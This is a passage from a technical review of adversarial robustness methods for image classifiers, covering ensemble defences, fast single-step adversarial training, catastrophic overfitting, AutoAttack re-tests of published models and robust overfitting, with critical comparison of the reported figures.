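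### Selecting one member

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) describes a method called synergy-of-experts (SoE), in which the ensemble follows whichever member is most confident about the input instead of averaging the members. Each member can then specialise in the inputs it handles best. But an attacker can fool the ensemble by making only one member wrong, provided that member is more confident than the others.

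Deng and Mu's measurements suggest that this danger is real. They compared averaging the members' probabilities with taking the highest probability any member gives to each class, which amounts to following the most confident member. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, switching from averaging to the maximum reduced the accuracy of a GAL ensemble from 36.76% to 9.26% and that of SoE from 32.68% to 18.37%.

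A randomised ensemble draws a member at random for each prediction. This is meant to make attacks harder because the attacker has to choose an alteration before knowing which member will be used. If each of two members can be fooled on an image but no single alteration fools both, an attack succeeds half the time against the randomised pair, compared with every time against either member alone.

The benefit of choosing an ensemble member at random depends on how often both members can be fooled on the same image, but not by the same alteration. Suppose that each of two members fails under attack on 50 of 100 images, and that 30 of these images are the same for both. If a single alteration can fool both members on each of the 30, the expected number of errors is 30 plus half of the remaining 40, or 50, which is no better than using either member alone. If 10 of the 30 have no such alteration,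 the expected number falls to 45. The expected error from randomising can never exceed the members' average error, but it can exceed that of the best member, which a developer could have used alone. A fair test must also attack all the members together, since an attack on one randomly drawn member may miss the alterations that fool several.

### Distributing the hardest examples

Deng and Mu try to prove that ensembles help and then use the proof to design a training method. Their theorem concerns ambiguous pairs, which are nearby examples that belong to different classes. Adversarial training makes such pairs harder to separate because it flattens the loss between them.

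Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and two networks each classify a pair of neighbouring examples, one from each class. The first network labels the A example correctly with a probability of 0.80, but wrongly labels the B example as A with a probability of 0.55. The second labels the B example correctly with 0.80, but wrongly labels the A example as B with 0.55. Each network gets one example right. Their average gives each example's correct class a probability of (0.80 + 0.45)/2, or 0.625, so the ensemble gets both right, because each network is more confident in its correct answer than in its wrong one.

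Under assumptions of this kind, the theorem gives a pair of networks a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than a single network. One assumption is that this pattern of a confident correct answer and a hesitant error has a probability of at least 42.5%. The proof covers only two plain, fully connected networks. It also counts errors on the given examples, not on the worst alterations an attacker could find, so it supports the accuracy of ensembles on difficult data more directly than their robustness.

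Interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) fine-tunes an existing ensemble. It uses PGD to generate adversarial examples against the whole ensemble, then assigns each example to one member, usually one that already gives the correct class a high probability. In an ensemble of eight, the member that gives the correct class the highest probability has a 50% chance of receiving the example, the second has a 25% chance, and the last has a 0.4% chance. When the ensemble is wrong, iGAT also adds a penalty that grows with the highest probability any member gives to any class.

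Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four kinds of ensemble, each with eight ResNet-20s. They report improvements of up to 17% relative to the original accuracy. The largest gain was for ADP on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy under PGD-20 rose 6.6 points, from 39.63% to 46.27%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy rose from 35.53% to 40.36%. DVERGE gained only 0.28 points under AutoAttack, and CLDL, a method that diversifies both predictions and gradients, gained 0.10. On CIFAR-100, iGAT lowered CLDL's accuracy from 15.52% to 14.36%.

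How the algorithm distributes the examples did matter for ADP. Accuracy under PGD was 42.60% with random assignment and fell to 41.31% when examples went to the members that did worst on them. Specialisation therefore seems to work better than training every member on the examples it handles worst.

The starting ensembles probably already included adversarial training. The DVERGE ensemble had 85.12% clean accuracy and 41.39% under PGD-20, very close to what Yang and colleagues reported for DVERGE with adversarial training. In their tests, DVERGE alone had 91.1% clean accuracy but only 10.7% under white-box attack. If the starting ensembles did include adversarial training, the natural baseline is adversarial training alone. Yang's group trained an ensemble of eight ResNet-20s this way, and it had 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.9% under PGD-50. The best iGAT ensemble had 84.96% clean accuracy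 and 46.27% under PGD-20, a weaker attack. The two groups trained and tested separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the diversity methods mainly recover clean accuracy and do not add white-box robustness.

### What ensembles cost, and averaging weights instead

Training one network on PGD-10 examples takes 11 passes per update. An ensemble of three takes 33, because each attack step and each update runs through every member. Each prediction also takes three times as much computation. A randomised ensemble runs only one member per prediction but still stores them all.

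Yang and colleagues measured the training time of three ResNet-20s on a single graphics processor. Ordinary training took 1.0 hour, ADP 2.0, GAL 7.5, DVERGE 10.5 and PGD-10 adversarial training 11.5. The last figure is close to the elevenfold increase expected from its number of passes. Pang and colleagues had reported that ADP added only about 10% to training time, from 204 to 227 seconds per epoch with five members. DVERGE becomes relatively slower as the ensemble grows, because every member trains on the examples made against every other member. This takes 6 training passes per batch with three members and 56 with eight, in addition to the passes needed to make the examples.

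Weight averaging is a much cheaper way to combine models. The algorithm keeps a second copy of the network's parameters and, after each update, moves it slightly towards the current ones:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta+0.001\,\theta$$

The copy is roughly an average over the last thousand updates, and the developer uses it for predictions. With PGD-10, training still takes 11 passes per update and prediction still runs one network. Keeping the copy adds only memory and a little arithmetic.

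For linear models, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, so the pair (2, 1) and (2, −1) would gain as much from weight averaging, which takes less computation. Separately trained neural networks generally cannot be merged this way. For example, a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and output weights 1 and −1 outputs x. A second network with the same units in reverse order computes the same function, but averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

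Developers average the weights of versions of a network from a single training run because the units stay in corresponding positions. These versions are closely related, so the same altered inputs are likely to fool most of them. Weight averaging can smooth out fluctuations between updates with almost no extra computation, but it is unlikely to produce the cancelling gradients that joint training can create between separate ensemble members.

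## Cost experiments: cheaper attacks and fewer training examples

Standard training on PGD-10 examples takes eleven passes per update. An ensemble multiplies that number by its size, and a curriculum removes some of the passes. Other methods need only one or two passes per update. A curriculum that halved the eleven passes would still need almost three times as many as a two-pass method. It would be worth using only if it produced a clearly more robust network.

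### Free training

Carried back as far as the input, a single backward computation gives both the parameter gradient that training needs and the input gradient that an attack needs. PGD training uses only one of the two in each pass. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi's group introduced in 2019, uses both. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the current alteration to the images and runs one pass.
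2. It updates the parameters with the parameter gradient.
3. It moves the alteration one step with the input gradient and keeps it inside the limit.
4. It repeats these steps on the same batch, usually eight times in all, and then uses the final alteration as the starting point for the next batch.

Free training updates the parameters on every pass, as ordinary training does. Its drawbacks are that each alteration targets the parameters from one update earlier and that the network trains on the same images several times in a row. Developers therefore use fewer epochs. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares many low-compute methods and proposes a new one. In its experiments, free training ran for 10 epochs with eight repeats, which takes 80 passes per training image. PGD-10 training for 30 epochs takes 330.

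### Fast training

*Fast is better than free* (2020), by Wong, Rice and Kolter, adds a random start to FGSM. When the limit is 8 on the 0–255 colour scale, the attack shifts each colour value by a random amount between −8 and 8 and computes the gradient at the shifted image. It then moves each value by 10 in the direction that raises the loss and limits the total change to 8 either way. Each update takes two passes, one for the attack and one for training, so 30 epochs take 60 passes per image.

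The random start makes the attack slightly weaker. If the gradient points upwards, a value that starts at −6 ends at 4, while one that starts at 5 would reach 15 but stops at 8. The average change over all starting points is 6.9 instead of 8.

On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, Teymourian and colleagues measured 42.23% accuracy under AutoAttack for free training, 42.48% for fast training and 46.15% for PGD-10 training. Free and fast training were therefore about 4 points less accurate than PGD-10 training, but used at most a quarter of the passes. Fast training is unreliable, however. On a wider, 28-layer network, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%, compared with 44.28% for free training.

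### What happens in catastrophic overfitting

That failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and it usually develops in less than an epoch. Accuracy under PGD drops to about zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed clean accuracy, so a developer who tests only with FGSM sees an improvement.

Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network classified 38.17% of images correctly after a step of 3/255 and 91.33% after a step of 5/255, which is higher than its clean accuracy of about 84%. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at both limits. The network had learned to classify images correctly at roughly the distance where training examples lay, but failed closer to the original image. The group call this epsilon overfitting.

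A one-dimensional example shows what the loss surface looks like. Let s be the distance moved in the attack direction, in units of pixel values, and suppose the loss rises above its original value by

$$0.1\,s\,(8-s)$$

At the original image the slope is 0.8, so linear extrapolation predicts that a step of 8 will add 6.4 to the loss. The real increase at s = 8 is zero, because the loss rises to a peak of 1.6 at s = 4 and then falls. FGSM steps past the peak and returns a harmless example, while PGD takes smaller steps and stops near the peak. Training on the harmless example does not penalise the peak, so the network rarely recovers by itself.

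The usual way to detect the problem is to attack some images with PGD at regular intervals and compare the result with FGSM's, which takes extra passes at every check. Teymourian's group propose PertAlign, a measure that needs almost no extra computation. It is the cosine between the input gradient that produced the attack and the input gradient at the altered image. The training pass can supply the second gradient by backpropagating through one more layer. PertAlign stays at 1 on a linear surface. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. That is about an eighth of an epoch, which is enough time for an algorithm to change the attack but not for a person to step in.

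### Two remedies and their price

Gradient alignment, or GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is random noise within the limit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the gradient points the same way everywhere within the limit, and it rises as the gradient's direction varies. It takes a lot of computation because it is calculated from gradients, so the algorithm has to differentiate through a backward pass.

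The other remedy, N-FGSM, requires no extra computation. De Jorge and colleagues (2022) doubled the range of the random start to between −16 and 16, took a step of 8, and stopped pulling the result back inside the limit. A colour value can therefore move as far as 24 from the original, three times the limit that the network has to withstand in tests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had attributed the success of the random start to the smaller average change it produces, but N-FGSM's larger changes contradict this explanation. Teymourian and colleagues suggest that variety matters, because the network cannot lower the loss at just one distance if training examples lie at many.

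*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) is the best source for actual training times. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one code base and trained each three times for 100 epochs. The table gives some of their results at 8/255 with 18-layer networks. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images, and LIET removes label information during training to prevent collapse.

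| Method | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 hours | Tiny-ImageNet AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 44.34% | 0.55 | 13.51% | 2.3 |
| Fast | 43.09% | 0.53 | 16.33% | 2.3 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.54 | 18.79% | 2.3 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 1.56 | 17.87% | 10.0 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 0.82 | 10.20% | 4.3 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 0.72 | 19.88% | 3.2 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 1.93 | 17.04% | 7.9 |
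| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 1.95 | 19.77% | 7.9 |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on whether the PGD baseline uses weight averaging. The single-step methods all used it, and it adds 6 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10 for about 1% more time. The best single-step methods come within half a point of PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10, and LIET matches it on Tiny-ImageNet. That is still a strong result for less than half the training time. Pan is also the first author of LIET, so independent confirmation of the ranking would be useful.

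N-FGSM is the simplest baseline for a curriculum to beat. It trains in just over a quarter of the time of PGD with weight averaging, and scores 2.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 point lower on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign is about as robust as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 but takes nearly three times as long to train, and on Tiny-ImageNet it takes longer than PGD training.

### SORA's adaptive step

N-FGSM varies the distance blindly. SORA, the method of Teymourian's group, estimates how far the attack should go. Let g be the input gradient at the start of the step, p its signs, and g′ the gradient at the end. If the loss is roughly quadratic along the attack direction, a step of size α should have been

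$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

The fraction in the denominator compares the slope at the end of the step with the slope at the start. In the one-dimensional example, the slope goes from 0.8 to −0.8, so the fraction is −1 and the formula shortens the step from 8 to 4, which lands exactly at the peak. If the slope does not fall, the formula has no finite answer, so the algorithm uses its maximum step of 16/255.

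Applying the correction to the same batch would take another pass. SORA instead uses a moving average of the fraction to set the step for the next batch, assuming that the parameters change little between updates and that all batches behave alike. For stability, it replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02. With these settings, the step shrinks only when the slope at the end falls below about 68% of the slope at the start. SORA then gives each colour value its own random step between zero and α*. An update takes two passes, as in fast training.

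On CIFAR-10, SORA and N-FGSM are about equally accurate under AutoAttack (43.83% and 43.95%), and SORA is 0.9 points ahead in clean accuracy. The similarity is expected because SORA used the largest step in nearly every batch. Its step size therefore rarely adapted, and it differed from N-FGSM mainly in how it added random variation.

PathMNIST, a set of 28 by 28 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, is much harder for single-step methods. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM had 1.90% accuracy and SORA had 35.54%. When the group removed the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random step for each colour value lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. This fits poorly with the group's emphasis on variety, because the size of the step matters far more on this dataset.

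The SORA paper's tables are less favourable than its claim that SORA is the only fast method that performs best, or close to it, in every setting. On Tiny-ImageNet with the wide network, SORA had 14.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM had 16.58%, although SORA's clean accuracy was 6 points higher. On PathMNIST, training with two PGD steps reached 40.84%, 5 points more than SORA, with one extra pass per update. PGD-10 training reached 50.70%.

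### The cost of tuning

Teymourian and colleagues also argue that many fast methods are fast only if the search for working settings is not counted. A method with two passes per update loses its advantage over PGD-10 training at the sixth trial run, when the runs together total twelve passes per update.

They tried seven combinations of noise and step size for N-FGSM on PathMNIST, which together took more computation than one PGD-10 run. The best combination had 37.08% accuracy under PGD-10, while a network trained on PGD-10 examples had 54.47% without any search. The best combination did not carry over to CIFAR-10, where it lowered N-FGSM's accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%. GradAlign's accuracy stayed below 9% at all five penalty strengths they tried.

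Results from two research groups show the same problem with NuAT. Its usual penalty strength suits datasets with about ten classes. Teymourian's group found that training collapsed on datasets with more classes, so they reduced the strength from 4 to 1, and on CIFAR-100 they got 22.19% under AutoAttack with an 18-layer ResNet. Pan and Yao got 14.41% with the same type of network, and their three runs varied widely. The two groups differed in other ways too, but NuAT evidently needs tuning for each dataset, since it ranks near the top on CIFAR-10 and near the bottom on CIFAR-100.

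The argument applies to SORA as well. Its developers tested 27 combinations of its three settings and calibrated two of the settings on PathMNIST, the dataset where it does best. Accuracy under PGD-10 ranged from 19.90% to 46.85% in that search. At two passes each, 27 runs take about as much compute as five PGD-10 runs. The rival methods used settings that their developers had mostly chosen for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the comparison on PathMNIST was not neutral.

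Such a search is worthwhile if the settings it finds also work on other datasets, and there is some evidence that they do. The group used the same settings on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, without tuning on it. SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.56%, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM and 17.18% for N-FGSM with an added penalty. This lead is much smaller than the one on PathMNIST.

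### Weaker attacks on images the model gets wrong

SORA sets one step range for the whole batch. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which images cause the collapse. They sorted each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class, then doubled the perturbation limit to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when the high-confidence images got the larger limit, but was prone to collapse when the low-confidence images did. The network already misclassified most of the low-confidence images.

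Their explanation is that a strong attack on a misclassified image amplifies the error, because the network can't yet recognise the object and learns the attack's pattern instead. This resembles the reasoning behind friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the first error. In a finer test with 32 groups, the researchers halved the limit for the four images in each batch that the network was least confident about. Although this changed only 3% of the images, clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47.

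Their method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), sets each image's limit from its confidence rank within the batch. In a batch of 128, the limit is 4/255 for roughly the eight images with the lowest confidence, 12/255 for the eight with the highest, and 8/255 for the rest. (The printed formula gives these limits only if ranks start from the lowest confidence, but the paper describes the opposite order.) For misclassified images, DDG also adjusts the training label to favour the correct class and reduce the weight on the most likely wrong one. A further penalty keeps the model's outputs on the original and altered images close.

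| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD-50 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 83.69% | 45.96% | 46.10% | 42.80% |
| N-FGSM | 80.35% | 48.51% | 47.37% | 44.54% |
| TDAT | 82.46% | 55.41% | 49.99% | 48.06% |
| DDG | 82.67% | 59.33% | 49.86% | 48.08% |

DDG, which Zhao and colleagues built on the 2024 single-step method TDAT, gains 3.9 points over TDAT under PGD-50 but only 0.02 under AutoAttack. The gap between the two test results grew from 7 points to 11, so the changes mainly made the network more resistant to attacks that maximise cross-entropy. The group suggest that sharper class boundaries make it harder to push an image towards an arbitrary wrong class but not towards the easiest one, which the Carlini–Wagner attack finds. The finding about low-confidence images is more useful than the method. The paper also says DDG needs about a tenth of the computation of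 multi-step training, but it uses two passes where multi-step training uses eleven, which is closer to a fifth.

### Attacking a quarter of the images

One can also keep the full PGD attack and apply it to fewer images. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack 25% of each batch and train on the rest unaltered. Their main rule favours images near the decision boundary. The margin of an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the chance of selection is proportional to

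$$\frac{1}{|\text{margin}|+\epsilon}$$

where ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An image with a margin of 0.5 is about ten times as likely to be picked as one with a margin of 5. Because the rule ignores the sign, it also tends to skip images that the network gets badly wrong, which agrees with the findings on error amplification. A second rule picks images whose parameter gradients point in nearly the same direction as the average for the batch. For the first two epochs, before the scores mean much, the choice is random.

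The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with PGD-40:

| Images attacked in training | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| 25%, at random | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| 25%, by gradient direction | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| 25%, by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |

On these figures, choosing images by margin gives 2 points more accuracy than attacking every image. Its 10-point advantage over random choice, for the same amount of computation, is more convincing. The comparison with full PGD training is weak because that baseline is poor. Teymourian's group measured 50.99% under PGD-10 for a ResNet-18 trained on PGD-10 examples, which is too far above the baseline for the extra attack steps to explain. The ordinarily trained network's 11.55% suggests that the test attack was weak, since such networks normally score zero at this limit. Ye and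 colleagues name AutoAttack in their set-up but report no result for it.

The saving is also smaller than the nearly twofold reduction the paper claims. Training time on CIFAR-10 fell from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, a saving of 22%, which is far less than single-step training saves. Attacking a quarter of the images with ten steps takes 2.5 passes per image on average, and training on the altered and clean images adds 1.25. The total is 3.75 passes instead of 11, so training should be almost three times as fast.

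### Comparing methods at equal settings

The next table uses only the experiments of Teymourian and colleagues, who trained every method on the same 18-layer network with a limit of 8/255. They trained for 30 epochs, or 10 for free training. The third column counts the settings they tried on PathMNIST, so a 1 means they used one fixed setting. The AutoAttack figures come from each method's standard settings. ELLE, a 2024 method, adds a penalty when the loss departs from a straight line between random points near the image.

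| Method | Passes per update | Settings tried | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 1 | 42.23% | 31.62% |
| Fast | 2 | 1 | 42.48% | 1.03% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 7 | 43.95% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 2 | 27 | 43.83% | 35.54% |
| GradAlign | 2, plus a forward computation | 5 | 42.49% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 2, plus a forward computation | 6 | 40.63% | 34.60% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 1 | 42.30% | 40.84% |
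| PGD-10 | 11 | 1 | 46.15% | 50.70% |

On a familiar dataset, N-FGSM gives most of the robustness of PGD-10 training with under a fifth of the passes. Two or more PGD steps are safer on an unfamiliar dataset, because a developer cannot know in advance whether a single-step method will collapse.

Counts of passes and training hours leave out failed runs. Fast training on an 18-layer ResNet averaged 14.15% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 20.01 percentage points. Those numbers are consistent with three runs in which one reached about 42% and the other two collapsed to zero. At that rate, a developer would need an average of three attempts to get one usable network, which raises the computation from two passes per update to the equivalent of six.

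Choosing the best checkpoint can hide such failures. For plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao report 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Teymourian's group reports 0.00%. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, so they probably saved the network before it collapsed. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires a multi-step attack at every check and leaves the developer with a network that stopped learning early.

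Memory can limit adversarial training more than time does. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training, is among the most robust single-step methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark. On Tiny-ImageNet, it needs 18.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, four times as much as N-FGSM or PGD training.

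## Independent re-tests: stronger attacks and matched training

The group that proposes a method usually chooses both the attack used to test it and the baseline used for comparison. A weak attack inflates the method's robust accuracy, and a poorly trained baseline exaggerates its improvement over earlier work. Other researchers have checked for both problems by running stronger attacks on published models and training competing methods with the same settings.

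### Published models under AutoAttack

In the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein ran the attack on 49 published models that have no random component. They used the developers' own networks where they could get them and retrained the others with the developers' code. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of the 49 models. It was lower by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight.

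The table gives the results closest to the variants discussed so far, plus one ensemble from a separate test of randomised models. All are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, except that the limit for ADP is 0.02, or about 5/255.

| Method | Published | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | −3.35 |
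| Free training | 46.19% | 41.47% | −4.72 |
| Fast training | 46.06% | 43.21% | −2.85 |
| MMA | 47.18% | 41.44% | −5.74 |
| Local linearisation | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| EnResNet, five members | 51.48% | 45.56% | −5.92 |
| ADP | 30.4% | 0.00% | −30.40 |
| ADP with adversarial training | 34.0% | 1.02% | −32.98 |

The test did not include the curriculum of Cai's group, dynamic training or friendly training. The most similar methods it did include were MMA (max-margin adversarial training) and local linearisation. MMA adapts the perturbation to each image, as customized adversarial training does. Its published accuracy was slightly higher than the standard network's, but under AutoAttack it was 2.6 points lower. The MMA network is also much narrower, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods. The results under single attacks are more informative. MMA's accuracy was 50.12% under AutoAttack's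 cross-entropy attack and 41.74% under its targeted attack on the rescaled margin, while the standard network's two figures differ by only 0.5 points. The MMA network was therefore robust mainly to cross-entropy attacks, as were several of the networks trained with fast methods.

AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of all of the 49 except local linearisation, a 2019 method that makes the loss closer to linear around each image. Its developers had already tested it with 200-step attacks from 180 starting points. Training began with a curriculum that raised the perturbation limit from zero to 8/255 over 15 epochs. The re-test confirms the accuracy of the whole method but does not show whether the curriculum contributed to it.

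The low-compute methods lost about as much as standard training did. Free training's deficit grew from 0.9 points in the published figures to 2.6 under AutoAttack.

In these re-tests, the choice of loss affected attack strength more than the number of steps, so developers who report PGD on cross-entropy with 20, 50 or 100 steps are varying the less important setting. Across the models trained for the per-pixel limit, the best version of PGD on cross-entropy with a fixed step size left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Adjusting the step size automatically reduced this to 54.00%, and replacing cross-entropy with the rescaled margin reduced it to 48.53%.

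### Why combining outputs can mislead a gradient attack

Ensembles pose an extra problem because the attack follows the gradient of the combined output, which can be a poor guide to fooling the members. Majority voting is the clearest example, since the number of votes changes only in jumps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

Averaging the members' probabilities gives a usable gradient, but the gradient can steer the attack towards a member whose failure wouldn't change the ensemble's answer. With two classes, a member's probability p changes with its score at a rate of p(1 − p). Suppose two members give the right class a probability of 99.99% and a third gives it 90%. The rate is about 0.0001 for each of the first two and 0.09 for the third, so the third has 900 times as much influence on the direction of the attack as either of the others, and the attack concentrates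 on it. Even if the attack drives the third member's probability to zero, the average is still 67% and the ensemble's answer is still right. All three rates are then close to zero and the attack stalls, although a different alteration might have made both of the other members misclassify the input.

An attacker who expects this can average the members' raw scores instead of their probabilities, as Grefenstette's group did when testing their own ensembles. Alternatively, the attacker can give more weight to the members that still classify the input correctly.

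Randomised ensembles can also mislead the attack, because each gradient comes from a randomly drawn member. Suppose the model draws one of two members for each prediction and, for one colour value, the first member's gradient is +3 and the second's is −1. The average is +1, so raising the value increases the expected loss, but a single draw points the wrong way half the time. Averaging 20 draws almost removes the problem, because the sign is wrong only if the second member comes up at least 16 times, which has about a 0.6% probability. Croce and Hein use this technique, known as expectation over transformation, for the randomised models they test, except one group whose random component has little influence. They average 20 gradients for each step, then classify the resulting image five times to measure the average accuracy.

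### What remained of the ensembles' gains

Breaking ADP, which trains ensemble members to disagree about the wrong classes, did not require any such refinement. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone reduced its accuracy from the published 30.4% to 0.18%, and the full set of attacks reduced it to zero. The test by Yang's group gave a similar result, 0.4% after 50 PGD steps, so the ten-step attack in the original experiments was too weak.

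The black-box Square Attack, in contrast, left the same ensemble with 88.55% accuracy. The ensemble looks very robust to an attacker limited to 5,000 queries but has no robustness to one who has its parameters.

The second ADP ensemble included adversarial training, but its robust accuracy still fell to 1.02%. Its clean accuracy of 91.22% is high for a network trained on full-strength PGD, and its published robust accuracy of 34.0% does not match the 36.2% that the developers gave for ADP with PGD training. The developers probably trained this ensemble on weaker attacks, so the result is weak evidence about ADP combined with standard adversarial training.

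ADP's first author, Tianyu Pang, later came close to conceding the point. ADP's entropy term works much like label smoothing, and Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that models trained ordinarily with label smoothing do not withstand attacks adapted to it or attacks with more steps. Deng and Mu's ADP ensembles did much better under AutoAttack, probably because they included adversarial training.

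EnResNet, a randomised ensemble of five residual networks, fared much better. Its published lead over the standard network was 4.4 points, which shrank to 1.5 under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 82.39%, almost 5 points lower than the standard network's. At the same limit, the other randomised models, which were not ensembles, lost between 13 and 38 points. So EnResNet's robustness is real, but the evidence that five networks beat one is weak, particularly since the two models differ in architecture and training.

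AutoAttack is also a general test, so an attack designed for a particular ensemble might do better. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested such adaptive attackers on security data instead of images, using five datasets of network traffic, malware and spam, with 12 detectors, 15 attacks and 8 defences. The ensembles combined decision trees, neural networks or both. The attackers combined several attack methods, or adversarial examples made on several other models, and adjusted the combination to the defence. Zhang et al. conclude that neither ensembles nor existing forms of ensemble adversarial training guarantee more robustness against such attackers.

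That conclusion is limited, since a defence can help on average without being guaranteed to. Zhang and colleagues also use "ensemble adversarial training" more broadly than Tramèr's group did, to include training one model on several attack methods. Their setting is also very different from image classification, because an altered malware file has to keep running and stay malicious, and a decision tree has no gradient for an attack to follow. They propose their own defence as well, and report that it resists the adaptive attacks, but that claim also needs independent testing.

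### What a standard test leaves out

A fixed test makes results comparable only for models it can handle. The public benchmark *RobustBench* therefore accepts a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its output generally has a non-zero gradient with respect to the input.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It does not solve an optimisation problem while making a prediction.

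These rules exclude two kinds of defence that most need independent testing. The first rule excludes models that round their inputs. The full method of Cai's group does this, and nearly all its reported gain came from rounding. The second rule excludes randomised ensembles, though ensembles that average fixed members are still eligible.

The benchmark's developers accept that this biases the leaderboard, but they consider a reliable figure more important than an open competition. They point out that averaging gradients is not always enough for a randomised model. They also cite a 2020 study in which Tramèr and others broke many defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. An adaptive test depends on the skill and effort of whoever designs it, so surviving one is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

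AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness for models that meet the rules. One network with a discontinuous activation function had a published accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. The benchmark's developers noticed that Square Attack had outperformed the gradient attacks, which should not happen if the gradients are informative. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

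AutoAttack is therefore much better at exposing false robustness claims than at confirming true ones. A large drop in robust accuracy shows that the original test was too weak, but a small drop does not rule out a stronger attack. Neither result explains why one network is more robust than another, because re-testing does not control for how the networks were trained.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

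In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped just after the first cut and then declined for the rest of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on new data tends to keep improving or level off, so developers usually train for as long as they can.

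They found this robust overfitting on all four datasets they tried. The table shows accuracy, converted from their error rates. The last figure in each row is an average over the final five epochs.

| Dataset and limit | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

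With ℓ2 limits, the loss was smaller on the first three datasets (1.2 to 5.7 points) but about 32 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet results are less certain because the group further trained networks that other researchers had released, and because accuracy under the per-pixel limit varied widely over the last epochs.

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the best epoch instead of the last. A developer who picks that epoch by accuracy on the test images has used the test to choose the model, which biases the result. Rice and colleagues measured this bias by choosing the epoch on 1,000 held-out training images instead. With an 18-layer network, the model chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the epoch that did best on the test images. The bias is therefore small in this case, and developers can avoid it by using held-out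 images.

Comparisons between adversarial training methods depend on whether each method used early stopping. TRADES reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20, which researchers regarded as a large improvement on standard adversarial training. But the TRADES code stops one epoch after it cuts the learning rate, while the usual baseline had trained to the end. When Rice's group continued training TRADES past that point, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they stopped standard PGD training early, it reached 57.7% with the same architecture and test attack. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains.

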